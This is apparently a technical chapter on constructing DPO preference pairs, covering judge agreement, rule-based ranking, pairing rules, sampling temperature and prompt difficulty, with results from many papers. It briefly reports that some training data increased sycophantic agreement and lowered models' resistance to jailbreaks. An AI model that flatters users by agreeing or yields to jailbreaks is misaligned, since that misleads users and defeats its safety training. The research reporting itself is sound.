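Simple agreement can make a judge seem better than it is. If people prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs, a judge that always chooses the longer answer agrees with them 80% of the time without assessing anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each side gives each label. In this example, with the labels "longer" and "shorter", $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 80%, so kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues found a kappa of at most 0.51 on MT-Bench, even though the best judges agreed with experts on about 85% of pairs. Chance probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 with two equally common labels, and the 85% leaves out pairs that the experts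 called ties. In a preference dataset, ties become pairs with an arbitrary label unless the developer filters them out.

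## Ranking completions by rule

A developer who has no judge, or doesn't trust one, can rank completions by a fixed rule. Rules take very little compute and always give the same result for the same text, but this consistency also makes their mistakes systematic.

| Rule | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | A completion and the known answer | Correct or incorrect | Faulty working that ends in the right answer passes |
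| Unit tests | A program and a set of tests | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed | A program with a bug outside the tested cases passes |
| Similarity to the gold answer | A completion and the gold answer | A score | Good answers in different words score low |
| Model size | The sizes of the two models that wrote the answers | The larger model's answer is chosen | The model also learns the larger model's habits |
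| Length or format | A completion | A count, or yes or no | The model overdoes whatever the rule counts |

### Answer checks and unit tests

For a prompt with a known answer, the procedure is short:

1. Sample several completions from the model.
2. Compare the final answer in each with the known one.
3. Pair correct completions with incorrect ones for the same prompt.
4. Train on the pairs, then sample from the new model and repeat.

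*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It paired correct and incorrect worked solutions over several rounds, and added an SFT term for the chosen solution to the DPO loss. The model writes both solutions in each pair, and the known answer is used only to check them. Training therefore can't lower the DPO loss by teaching the model to tell two writers apart, a shortcut that may explain what went wrong with some of the safety data in *More is Less*.

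In the jacket example, B, C and D pass the check and A fails, so the possible pairs are B over A, C over A and D over A. All three pairs are right, but the check can't rank B, C and D against each other. It would also pass a completion with faulty reasoning, such as "20% of 40 is 8, which rounds up to 10, so the price was €50."

When completions are programs, they can be ranked by whether they pass unit tests. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and a completion tracks the largest number seen so far, starting from zero. This program passes every test that contains a positive number, but returns zero for a list of negative ones. If the tests include no such list, the faulty program can become the chosen answer. Ranking by the share of tests passed gives a finer order than pass or fail, but a program that fails one essential test may then rank above one that fails two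 trivial ones.

In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an answer check to train a model that monitors AI agents operating phone apps. The model receives screenshots from before and after an action and decides whether the action worked and helped with the task. It first writes what the action required and what it should have changed, then gives a rationale and a yes-or-no verdict.

The training data contained 880 actions with verdicts that people had checked. For each action, the researchers sampled five responses at temperature 0.8. Responses with the right verdict could become chosen answers, and those with the wrong verdict could become rejected answers. Each action could produce at most two pairs. The total was 559 pairs, so at least 321 of the 880 actions produced none.

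Guo and colleagues note that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. This matters more for yes-or-no questions than for the jacket problem, where faulty working seldom leads to exactly €50. If a model reasons soundly 70% of the time and otherwise guesses between yes and no, 85% of its verdicts will be correct. Of those correct verdicts, 18% will come with an unsound explanation, and DPO will raise the probability of the explanation along with the verdict.

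The finished model gave the right verdict on 82.2% of 1,082 test actions, compared with 80.9% after SFT alone. It accepted more of the valid actions (86.8%, up from 79.1%) but rejected fewer of the invalid ones (76.1%, down from 83.2%). Between SFT and DPO, the researchers also trained the model on GPT-5.2's responses and with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the 559 pairs contributed.

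### Prompts that are always or never solved

Each pair needs a correct completion to choose and an incorrect one to reject, so a prompt yields no pairs if its completions are all correct or all incorrect. With eight independent samples and a success rate of $p$, the chance of at least one pair is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. The last column in the table assumes that each completion appears in at most one pair, so the number of pairs is the smaller of the correct and incorrect counts.

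| Success rate | Chance of at least one pair | Average number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 2.9 |
| 80% or 20% | 83% | 1.6 |
| 95% or 5% | 34% | 0.4 |
| 99% or 1% | 8% | 0.1 |

*HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested which mathematics problems are worth sampling. It estimated a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's success rate on each problem from 100 samples, and defined boundary problems as those with a rate between 12.5% and 87.5%. DPO on boundary problems alone scored 0.2 points higher than DPO on all problems. Training on only the easier or only the harder problems gave much worse results. However, those two groups also yield fewer pairs from the same number of samples, so the experiment doesn't show that each of their pairs is less useful for training.

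Drawing 100 samples for every problem would take too much compute. The researchers' method draws three per problem, uses them with a reward model to estimate difficulty, and draws the remaining samples for the likely boundary problems. With an average of eight samples per problem, it beat the best competing method by 1.4 to 2.2 points on three base models. For each problem, it pairs the correct solutions that the reward model scores highest with the highest-scoring incorrect ones. The chosen solution is then less likely to have poor working, provided that the reward model can recognise it.

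The supply of pairs also changes as the model improves. Problems it used to solve half the time stop producing pairs once it solves them reliably, while some it never solved begin to produce them. A developer who repeats the procedure on the same prompts will eventually need harder ones.

### Similarity to the gold answer

If a prompt has a gold answer but no answer that a rule can check, the developer can choose the completion closest to the gold answer and reject the one furthest away. A simple measure is word overlap. If a completion has $a$ words, the gold answer has $b$ and they share $m$, the score is

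$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a + b}$$

The score is 1 if the two texts have exactly the same words and 0 if they have none in common. The next table shows the scores for the jacket example, based on words and numbers but not symbols. It also includes the altered gold answer from earlier: "€48. The sale price is 80% of the original, and 40 × 1.2 = 48."

| Completion | Words | Shared with the gold answer | Score | Quality |
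|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered gold answer | 13 | 10 | 0.77 | Wrong |
| C | 21 | 9 | 0.53 | As good as the gold answer |
| D | 40 | 12 | 0.45 | Better than the gold answer |
| B | 35 | 9 | 0.38 | Correct but clumsy |
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.35 | Wrong |

The wrong answer ranks first because it reuses the gold answer's sentence. C loses points for explaining the calculation in fifths. D shares more words with the gold answer than C does, but its check of the result adds many words that the gold answer lacks, which lowers its score. A developer who paired the highest-scoring completion with the lowest would train the model to prefer one wrong answer over another.

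Embeddings reduce the problem with wording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The developer then ranks completions by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the gold answer's. C should do better on this measure because it means the same thing as the gold answer. But one wrong number or a missing "not" leaves the topic and nearly all the content the same, so the vector often barely changes.

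Neither measure can reward a completion for being better than the gold answer, because any improvement is also a difference from it. Similarity is therefore most useful when the gold answer largely determines what a good completion contains, as in extracting facts from a document. For the jacket problem, it would be better to check for €50 first and use similarity, if at all, only to rank the completions that pass.

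### Model size as the label

A rule can also rank answers by the size of the model that generated them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two models from the same family answer each prompt, then marked the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller one's as rejected. They hypothesize that such pairs can improve a model that is already as good as either of those two, because DPO learns from the difference in quality (the delta) rather than by imitating the chosen text.

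Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had built preference data for it by collecting answers from many strong models and having GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, and replaced all the answers.

| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
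|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

On the same benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.5 and the 1.5B model 45.8, so the trained model scored almost six points above the better of the two models that wrote its data. Imitating weaker models' answers doesn't produce this kind of gain. In a separate test with answers from older and weaker models, SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

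The labels are noisy, since the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Relabelling all the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences gave an average of 62.9, slightly lower than with the size labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels also wrote answers about 200 characters longer, which suggests that the judge favoured longer answers.

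To explain the result, Geng and colleagues analyse a much simpler model, a linear classifier that learns from two teachers. Each classifier is a direction in space, and it is more accurate the closer it is to the true direction. On average, training moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. The stronger teacher is closer to the true direction, so this difference points partly towards it even if both teachers are poor. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors, and in a space with many dimensions, the errors of randomly chosen teachers rarely reinforce the student's. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. But two real models from the same family are not chosen at random, and they can differ in the same irrelevant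 ways on every prompt.

The rule fails in two of the paper's own results. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The benefit of training grew with the difference in quality within a pair, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. But DPO made the model worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. In these pairs, both models were much stronger than the one being trained, so the rejected answers contained behaviour it should have been learning.

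The other failure concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Average resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, compared with 79.1 with the original judged data. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 to the smaller model's 71.1, so the size rule favored completions from the model with less resistance to jailbreaks.

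These results also seem to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen answers matters far more than the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Part of the disagreement is about when better chosen answers stop helping. Geng and colleagues found that they helped while the model writing them was weaker than the model being trained, but added little after that.

### Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

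The size-labelled pairs in Olmo 3's preference data come from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, which differ in size much more than the models in the best Tülu experiment. According to the RLHF Book lecture slides *from research to practice*, the developers also added weak models to the pool for the judged pairs and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Both halves of the data therefore rely on a large gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers.

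*Olmo 3* reports that the larger model's answers were also longer. For chat and multi-turn data, the developers limited the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that training on these pairs also increased sycophantic agreement.

Hugging Face's SmolLM3 is a model with 3 billion parameters that can answer with or without reasoning first. The lecture slides describe its preference data as similar to Olmo 3's. BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, an unofficial summary of the developers' guide, says the completions came from the same two models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. It also mentions a reward model that scores several candidates per prompt, so the preference labels may not have been based only on model size.

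### Biases of a fixed pair of models

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that using the same two models for every prompt makes the writers too easy to tell apart. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. A classifier that uses only this feature, and guesses when both answers have it or both lack it, picks the chosen answer with probability

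$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If a feature such as bold text appears in 90% of one model's completions and 30% of the other's, a classifier using only that feature is right 80% of the time, with no information about quality. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the difference in style between the two models remains. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bold text than the smaller one on mathematics and less in conversation, the overall shares may be equal while the feature still predicts the label within each subject.

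To test the size rule, the researchers took the prompts from a judged dataset for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and had pairs of models write new answers. The table shows the change in average score across seven benchmarks for four trained models.

| Trained model | Original judged data | Size pairs, average of five pairs of models | Nine models in three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
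| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Judged data did better than size pairs for every model. In a first round of tests, which preferred Qwen3 4B's completions over Qwen3 0.6B's, three of six trained models got worse, one of them by 3 points. That round used the same learning rates as for the judged data. The researchers later found that size pairs often needed lower rates, so the worst results may be partly due to learning rates that were too high.

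The answers did differ in ways that have little to do with quality:

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original judged data | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

The OLMo 2 answers did not differ in length, but their format still indicated which model wrote them. The researchers trained a classifier on 11 format features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text and the marker before the final answer. Guessing would score a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 50% of the time. The classifier did so 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% of the time for another pair of models, which the researchers selected as an extreme case.

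During training, models also ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one about 27 percentage points more often on size pairs than on judged pairs, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Labels that are easier to predict could explain this gap on their own, but together with the poor benchmark results, the gap suggests that the models were learning to recognise the writer.

The researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew each pair from two different tiers. The middle tier supplied chosen answers in some pairs and rejected ones in others, so its habits appeared on both sides. These pairs beat the average of the size pairs for three of the four models, as the last column of the first table shows, but they never matched the judged data. The nine models also wrote answers of different quality from the original pairs, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.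 The most direct test would have been to remove the format differences and train again, which the researchers didn't do. The two benchmarks for instructions and mathematics that helped rank the models were also part of the final evaluation.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Both groups started with an OLMo 2 model that had been through SFT and compared training it on size pairs with training it on judged data. Geng and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version and ranked completions from Qwen 2.5 3B above those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Curci and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter version and five pairs of models. The average result across those five pairs appears below.

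| Change in score | 7B, size pairs | 7B, judged data | 1B, size pairs | 1B, judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.0 | +5.8 | −0.3 | +7.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +7.7 | +7.4 | +0.3 | +4.5 |
| GSM8K | +7.1 | +9.6 | +0.5 | +6.3 |

Size pairs nearly matched judged data in the first experiment but had almost no effect in the second. Length may be one reason. In the data from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, whereas in the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs the chosen answer was usually longer. But the OLMo 2 pairs had no such bias and gave the 1B model some of its worst results, with falls of 0.4 and 0.9 points.

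The strength of the rejected answers may matter more. Geng and colleagues took theirs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was weaker on average than both models they trained. In three of the five pairs that Curci and colleagues used, the rejected answers came from a model that was better at GSM8K than the 1B model in training. For example, the finished version of OLMo 2 1B solved 67% of the problems and the SFT version 52%, so training pushed the SFT version away from the answers of a more capable model. This resembles the failure of 72B over 32B. The two pairs whose rejected answers came from Qwen3 0.6B did slightly better, with gains of 0.5 and 0.7 points.

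That explanation doesn't fit all the results, because the OLMo 2 pairs worked better than the Qwen3 ones for training Qwen2 1.5B. Curci and colleagues also didn't test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that had worked best before. Until someone trains the same model on both sets of pairs, a developer should treat the size rule as a shortcut that needs a test run, and use a model weaker than the one being trained to write the rejected completions.

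### Length and format rules

A developer can use length or format to rank answers, or only to filter pairs that another rule has already labelled. These uses have very different effects, as Geng and colleagues showed in a small experiment on bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Headings in the chosen answer | Headings in the rejected answer | Average after DPO |
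|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on the answers with three headings lowered the average number of headings to 4.4, closer to the examples. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs favored more headings but included no examples where an answer had too many. A rule that always prefers the shorter answer could likewise produce a model that leaves out necessary explanations.

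In the last row, both answers had three headings, and the habit hardly changed. Filtering for pairs that match on a feature therefore removes most of the pressure on that feature, and the label can depend on something else. Guo and colleagues did this for format by requiring both answers in a pair to be complete and to contain all the required fields, so the model couldn't learn to tell them apart by a missing field.

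Length filters can limit either the difference or the ratio between the lengths of two answers. A ratio limit is stricter than a fixed difference for short answers and looser for long ones. In the jacket example, Olmo 3's limit of 100 tokens would allow D over A because both answers are short, while LLM-jp-4's maximum ratio of 1.5 removes that pair. If the answers were 900 and 1,050 tokens long, Olmo 3's limit would remove the pair and LLM-jp-4's would allow it.

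Rules can also remove broken text. Small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the maximum length. Geng and colleagues suspect this is why the rejected answers from Qwen 2.5 0.5B averaged 1,318 tokens and the chosen ones only 777. Pairs like these mostly teach the model being trained to avoid a fault it may not have. Curci and colleagues discarded every answer that had reached the length limit, whichever model wrote it. If they had removed such answers only from the chosen side, every unfinished answer left in the dataset would have been a rejected one.

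Ranking by length or format makes sense when the prompt sets the requirement. If a user asks for at most 50 words, a completion of 45 words should beat an equally good one of 90. Ranking by word count alone would put a 45-word answer with a factual error above a correct one of 52 words, so the developer still needs to check the content separately. It also helps to include prompts that ask for long answers, so that the model learns to follow the requested length instead of always writing less.

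## Turning a ranking into pairs

After a judge or reward model scores K completions for a prompt, the developer has to decide which completions to pair and whether to keep the prompt. The number of samples and the sampling temperature affect how good the best completion is and how far apart the scores are.

### The gain from more samples

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution. The table shows how many standard deviations the chosen answer is above the average sample if the developer always picks the highest-scoring answer.

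| Samples | Perfect scorer | Scorer with a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.65 |

Going from 4 samples to 16 costs four times as much and adds 0.74 standard deviations. Quadrupling again, to 64, adds only another 0.58.

The last column multiplies the first by 0.6, the assumed correlation between score and true quality. A scorer with correlation $\rho$ puts two random samples in the right order with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$, which is about 70% here. Sixteen samples ranked by this scorer are about as useful as four ranked by a perfect one, so improving the scorer can take fewer resources than drawing more samples.

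The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that score and quality are jointly normal, so that their relationship is the same at the extremes as in the middle. This may fail for large K, because the highest scores may go to answers that the scorer overrates. The correlation also has to hold among answers to the same prompt. A reward model can correlate well with quality over a whole dataset by giving low scores to answers to hard prompts, but that doesn't help it choose among eight answers to one of those prompts. And if the samples are nearly identical, an improvement of one standard deviation is very small.

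Scoring unfinished answers might reduce the compute needed for a large K. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the first 100 tokens of answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that these scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the scores of the full answers. A developer could therefore start many answers and finish only some of them. The figure probably overstates how well this would work, because it appears to pool different prompts, and because some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, so their partial and full scores were identical.

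### Which completions to compare

In the jacket example, a judge gave D a 9, C an 8, B a 6 and A a 2. Pairing the best answer with the worst gives D over A. Pairing the best with a random other answer could give D over C, whose scores are only a point apart. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) describes a third rule, pairing the best answer with every other one, which here gives D over C, D over B and D over A. Using all possible pairs gives six, or five if the scores must differ by at least two points.

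The next table compares these rules for eight samples, under the same assumptions as before and with a correlation of 0.6.

| Rule | Pairs per prompt | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 | 92% |
| Best against a random other | 1 | 78% |
| Best against every other | 7 | 78% |
| All pairs | 28 | 70% |
| All pairs at least one standard deviation apart in score | 13 on average | 82% |

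Pairing the best answer with the worst gives the most reliable labels but uses only two of the eight answers. It is also the most common rule. For example, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) samples five answers at temperature 0.8, scores them with a reward model and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

An early comparison of these rules came from Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from a Llama 2 7B model at temperature 1 and kept every pair for which

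$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two reward-model scores. This is a minimum score gap in another form. With $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, the gap has to exceed 2.2 points.

On both of Khaki and colleagues' datasets, this rule beat best against worst, which beat the other ways of choosing pairs. The model trained on best-against-random pairs scored below the SFT model on MT-Bench. They suggest that a random rejected answer is sometimes a good one, which fits the lower label accuracy in the table. Some of their own rule's lead may come from more training data, because it can produce up to 120 pairs from 16 answers, while best against worst produces one. A fixed gap also takes most of its pairs from the prompts with the widest spread of scores, so a developer who uses it may want to cap the number of pairs per prompt.

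### Best against worst with hundreds of samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that pairing the best answer with the worst does not keep improving results as K grows, even if those pairs have the most reliable labels. They sampled answers to UltraFeedback prompts at temperature 0.8 and trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO. The figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

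| Model | Before DPO | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version after SFT | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, base version after SFT | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

Increasing K from 2 to 5 helped every model, but the gains did not continue. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 46.9 with 20 samples, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

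To find out why, the researchers stopped using ranks and chose answers by their position in each prompt's score distribution. From 200 samples per prompt, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and those with scores closest to the mean $\mu$, to $\mu \pm \sigma$ and to $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. These seven positions make 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of the four models. Rejecting the answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$ generally worked best, as long as the chosen answer was the highest-scoring one or the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$.

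They repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 samples.

| Rejected answer | Highest score chosen | Answer at μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

Using the answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$ as the rejected one, instead of the worst answer, raised the win rate by 7 points in the first column and 11 in the second. But the exact position matters less than the paper's emphasis on $\mu - 2\sigma$ suggests, because with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one, any rejected answer between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and the mean gave nearly the same result. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The win rate was clearly lower only when the rejected answer was the worst one or above average.

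Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of best-against-worst pairs to overfitting on outliers. Of the six sets of pairs whose training loss they recorded, this one had the lowest loss but not the best win rate. They argue theoretically that the score gap grows with K until the loss is almost flat and provides little signal. This argument is incomplete because the DPO loss depends on the implicit rewards of the model being trained, not on the reward model's scores.

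Another possible explanation for the drop is that the worst of 400 answers is a different kind of text, such as one that is cut off or repeats itself. Training against it would then correct a fault the model almost never has. The size of the drop suggests this. If the scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 400 would lie about 3 standard deviations below the mean, only one further than $\mu - 2\sigma$. Moving the rejected answer from the mean down to $\mu - 2\sigma$ had hardly any effect, so moving it one more standard deviation should not cause a 7-point drop. The paper doesn't describe the lowest-scoring answers, so this explanation is a guess.

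A developer rarely has hundreds of samples, so the researchers propose a simpler rule:

1. Sample five answers and reject the lowest-scoring one.
2. Sample more answers, up to n in total.
3. Choose the highest-scoring of all n.

The paper describes the lowest of five samples as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but under a normal distribution it is expected to fall only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The rule works anyway, which is more evidence that a moderately bad answer is adequate as the rejected one. As n grew from 5 to 200, win rates rose for all four models, apart from a small drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct between 100 and 200.

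The benefit of so many samples is uncertain. With 400 samples and the rejected answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 49.1, compared with 45.2 in the researchers' own run with five samples. But they also list an earlier team's five-sample DPO run, which scored 48.2. The two five-sample runs used nearly the same recipe, yet their scores differ by 3 points, almost as much as the 3.9-point gain from using 80 times as many samples.

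### Temperature and the spread of scores

A higher temperature makes samples more varied, which gives the scorer more to choose from, but it also produces more broken text. In an invented example, a model writes a 300-token answer. At each step, two sensible tokens have probabilities of about 60% and 40%, and a thousand nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%.

| Temperature | Chance of the second sensible token | Answers with at least one nonsensical token |
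|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36% | Under 0.01% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 3% |
| 1.3 | 42% | 65% |

Above a sampling temperature of 1, useful variety hardly increases, but most answers contain an error that no one would write. Pairing the best answer with the worst would nearly always make one of these answers the rejected one.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, largely avoids this. At each step, it keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the model in the example would never pick a nonsensical token at any of the three temperatures. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* used this setting to complete Shakespeare's sonnets. The completions matched the originals worst at temperature 0.5 and best at around 1.5, a temperature that would often ruin text without the cut-off. The comparison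 measured average output quality, so it doesn't show which temperature makes the best pairs.

The right temperature also depends on K, because variety helps more when there are more samples to choose from. Suppose a higher setting increases the standard deviation of quality by 30% but lowers the average by 0.4 of the original standard deviation. With a perfect scorer, the best of two samples drops from 0.56 to 0.33 original standard deviations above the old average. The best of eight barely changes, from 1.42 to 1.45, and the best of 16 rises from 1.77 to 1.90.

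Few experiments have varied the temperature directly. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) did so with Gemma 2 2B over three rounds of DPO. Lowering the temperature improved results down to 0.9, which the paper attributes to rejected answers becoming harder to tell from chosen ones. Below 0.9, the samples became so similar that training suffered. The threshold differed between models, and experiments in *Finding the Sweet Spot* worked well at 0.8.

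Wang and colleagues sampled ordinary answers at a temperature of 0.8 but used 0.6 for answers whose first few tokens came from a stronger model, to keep the rest of each answer close to what their own model would write. Other recipes only state a setting. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) uses 0.8, and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* combines 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. None of this is good evidence for a particular temperature. A proper test would keep K, the scorer and top-p fixed, and count broken answers at each temperature to separate the two effects.

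Another option is to vary an answer's plan more than its wording. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) has the model write an intent and then the answer, each with its own temperature. In its DPO experiments, using a higher temperature for the intent than for the answer raised answer scores at the same level of diversity, by over 25% in some cases. On another benchmark, separate temperatures made no difference.

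### Difficult prompts

Almost every prompt has a best and a worst answer, but some prompts may not be worth training on. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward-model score of ten samples, treating prompts with low averages as hard. It then trained on the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, using different groups of UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

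| Training prompts | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Hardest 25% | 24.2 | 26.0 |
| Same number of easier prompts, average of three draws | 29.5 | 28.6 |
| All | 34.4 | 29.2 |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 27.9 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 31.4 |

Training on the easiest 30% of prompts gave better results than training on the full dataset. The researchers chose 30% after testing several percentages on AlpacaEval 2, so the gain on that benchmark is probably somewhat inflated. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the gains over the full dataset were smaller, at 1.3 points for Tülu and 1.9 for Mistral.

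Low-quality chosen answers do not seem to be the main problem. For the hardest prompts, Xiao and colleagues tried the best of 20 samples instead of five, as well as answers from Llama 3 70B. Neither change meaningfully improved on the full dataset's 34.4, and one version using the 70B model's answers scored 26.1. Training on easy prompts before hard ones gave 33.8. They conclude that the limit is the model's own ability. A more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, did almost equally well on hard and easier prompts, with win rates of 34.3 and 34.8.

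However, average reward is a questionable measure of difficulty. A reward model trained on preference pairs learns only differences between answers to the same prompt, so its training doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable between prompts. A low average could reflect a subject that the reward model tends to score low. The measure has some support, since GPT-4o's difficulty ratings fell into the same quarter as average reward for over 85% of a sample of 800 prompts, but a developer should read some of the prompts before discarding them.

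The result also differs from that of *HS-STAR*, where mathematics problems of medium difficulty worked best, but the easiest problems in *HS-STAR* produced few pairs. A reward model can rank five good answers to an easy chat prompt, and learning from those differences may be enough to raise the trained model's win rate in conversation without helping it solve anything new.

### Pairs with a small implicit reward gap

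A developer can also filter individual pairs by difficulty. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use a DPO-trained model and its reference model to calculate the implicit reward of each answer. They subtract the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest difference, which are the hardest for the model to order. They then train a different model on those pairs.

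The reasoning is based on DPO's gradient weight, which shrinks as the gap grows. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a Tülu 3 8B model trained on four preference datasets.

| Dataset | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest gaps | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.58 | 17.92 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 19.60 | 20.56 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 17.53 | 18.41 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.74 |

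Selection consistently added about a point over a random tenth of the data. The comparison with the full datasets is less informative, because a random tenth of Skywork also beat the full dataset. The training settings may not have suited the larger set. On Skywork, calculating the gaps, selecting the pairs and training took 83 minutes, against 126 for training on everything.

The method ranks pairs by signed gap, so the most negative gaps come first, even though the researchers describe negative gaps as undesirable because the trained model then prefers the rejected answer and the label may be wrong. Mislabelled pairs may therefore be concentrated at the top of the ranking. This could explain the results when the researchers trained reward models on parts of SHP and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known preferences. Accuracy was 62.8% with the first 5% of pairs, 70.6% with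 10% and 71.1% with 15%. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause of the lower accuracy at 5%, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and reward models trained on 6,000 selected pairs from UltraFeedback reached 73.3%.

Selecting pairs with small gaps can also remove useful subjects from the dataset. Reward models trained on the selected tenth of Skywork scored 61% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 84% for those trained on the full dataset.

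This filter is compatible with the minimum score gap in *RS-DPO* because the two gaps measure different things. A large gap in an independent scorer's ratings suggests that the label is right, while a small implicit reward gap suggests that the model has not yet learned it. A developer could require both, which would also remove many of the mislabelled pairs, though neither paper tests the combination.

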